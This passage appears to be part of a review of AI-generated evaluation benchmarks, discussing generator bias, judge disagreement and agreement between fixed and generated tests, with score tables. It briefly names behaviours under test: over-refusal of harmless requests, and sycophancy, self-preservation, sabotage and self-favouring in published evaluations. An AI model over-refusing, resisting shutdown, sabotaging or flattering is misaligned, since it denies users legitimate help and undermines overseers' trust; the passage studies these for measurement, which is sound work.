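Zheng and colleagues found that models with more rejected questions also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62). They infer that many tests look hard only because they are flawed. This is plausible, but the correlation is based on only six question-writing models, and it shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures.

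They also found that a model's skill at answering questions was only loosely related to its skill at writing them (a rank correlation of 0.37). If a newer and stronger model replaces a retired generator, it will therefore not necessarily write better tests, or tests of the same difficulty.

Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) directly compare generators in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*. To answer their questions, a model must find the flaw in a short text, such as a sentence that strays off topic or contradicts the rest. One model, the "teacher", writes an easy question, and another checks that it is fair. A third, the "student", tries to solve it. Whenever the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version, until the student fails or the process reaches a limit.

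The repeatability test used Gemini 2.0 Flash in all three roles. GPT-4o mini's average score stayed largely stable as the set grew from 350 questions to 7,000. This is limited evidence of repeatability, because each round added questions to the previous ones instead of starting again. The last two rounds shared 95% of their questions, so their scores could hardly differ. The experiment also tested only one model.

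The comparison between generators was much less reassuring. Each of four models produced a set of 700 questions, filling all three roles itself. The table shows the four models' scores on each set.

| Model under test | Set by GPT-4o | Set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Set by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Set by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.4% | 62.7% | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.9% | 63.3% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
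| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9% | 61.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.4% | 64.6% | 43.6% | 51.4% |

GPT-4o scored 28 points lower on Llama's questions than on its own, although all four question sets came from the same written procedure. A tester could use anchor items to correct for a difference in difficulty alone, but the gaps between models also changed. GPT-4o was level with Gemini on GPT-4o's questions and almost 14 points behind on Llama's. With 700 questions, that gap is far too large to be chance.

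Yoa and colleagues looked for a simpler bias, in which models do better on questions written by models from their own family, and found no consistent sign of it. They also generated a set with a different model in each of the three roles. The ranking was broadly similar to the average of the four single-model sets, except that Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from first to third of the seven models compared. Some fall was to be expected, because the mixed set favours questions that the student got wrong, and Gemini was the student. Mixing generators probably helps even out their quirks, but one mixed set is too little evidence to be sure.

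### Whether fixed and generated tests agree

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared rankings from fixed tests with rankings from newly generated ones. The tests covered safety (refusing harmful requests), over-refusal (refusing harmless ones), hallucination (giving false answers) and privacy (leaking personal details). The generated questions were based on outside material to avoid relying on the generator model for the facts. The hallucination questions came from Wikipedia articles, and many of the safety prompts came from records of real incidents involving AI. For privacy, a program inserted invented personal details into legal and medical documents, much as in a template test.

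Each test was generated three times. The table compares the agreement among those three versions with the agreement between the generated test and an existing fixed one, both measured by Kendall's rank correlation.

| Behaviour | Between generated versions | Between generated and fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Over-refusal | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Hallucination | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Privacy | 0.96 | 0.49 |

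The first column converts the published stability scores back into correlations, and the privacy figure in the second is calculated from the published scores of 24 models. For every behaviour, the generated versions correlated more strongly with each other than with the fixed test. On safety they correlated almost perfectly with each other and not at all with the fixed test, so their repeatability did not indicate how an established test would rank the models.

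Deniz and colleagues attribute the correlation of −0.02 between the fixed safety score and the generated test to the fixed score, which averages tests of two different behaviours. Seven tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two check whether its replies contain harmful language. When they used only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.67. Fixed tests can therefore agree reasonably well with generated ones if both measure the same behaviour.

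The size of the original disagreement depends heavily on which models are compared. The five Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on the generated safety test but were among the lowest on the fixed one, partly because they did badly on the tests for harmful language. The correlation in the published scores is about −0.10 for all 24 models and 0.26 without the Qwen models. For ten models that also appear in another fixed safety test, it was 0.47 even without separating the two kinds of test.

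While the safety test was being generated, three small models tried each question so that the generator could adjust the difficulty. Deniz and colleagues also tried replacing these with three much stronger models, which barely changed the final ranking (a correlation of 0.93). However, they kept the same model to write the questions, and Yoa and colleagues' results suggest that changing that model matters more.

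Changing the judge preserved the ranking fairly well (0.87) but not the scores. The main judge rated 75% of replies as safe on average, and the second judge 96%. For GPT-4o, the two figures were 42% and 93%, so a company that requires 90% of replies to be safe could accept or reject the model depending on the judge. The second judge let more replies pass because its rules had no category for some of the harms in the test, such as manipulation. The study's main results list GPT-4o at 68%, not 42%, under the main judge, so individual scores may be unreliable.

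### Fixed prompts for exact comparisons

Testers who need every model to face identical questions can tell Bloom's ideation model to write out the exact prompts and its rollout model to use them word for word. Gupta and colleagues recommend ordinary Bloom tests for measuring how often a behaviour occurs across varied situations, but advise against them for experiments that need identical conditions, such as changing one word of a prompt to see its effect.

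Fixing the prompts works only for conversations with one question and one answer, because any later question would depend on the model's reply. Of Anthropic's four published tests, only the test of whether a model favours itself has that form. The sycophancy and self-preservation tests last five turns, and the sabotage test lasts 15. Even with fixed prompts, a judge model scores the answers, so changing the judge can still change the scores. If the tester publishes the prompts, they become a frozen benchmark, with the usual risk of contamination.
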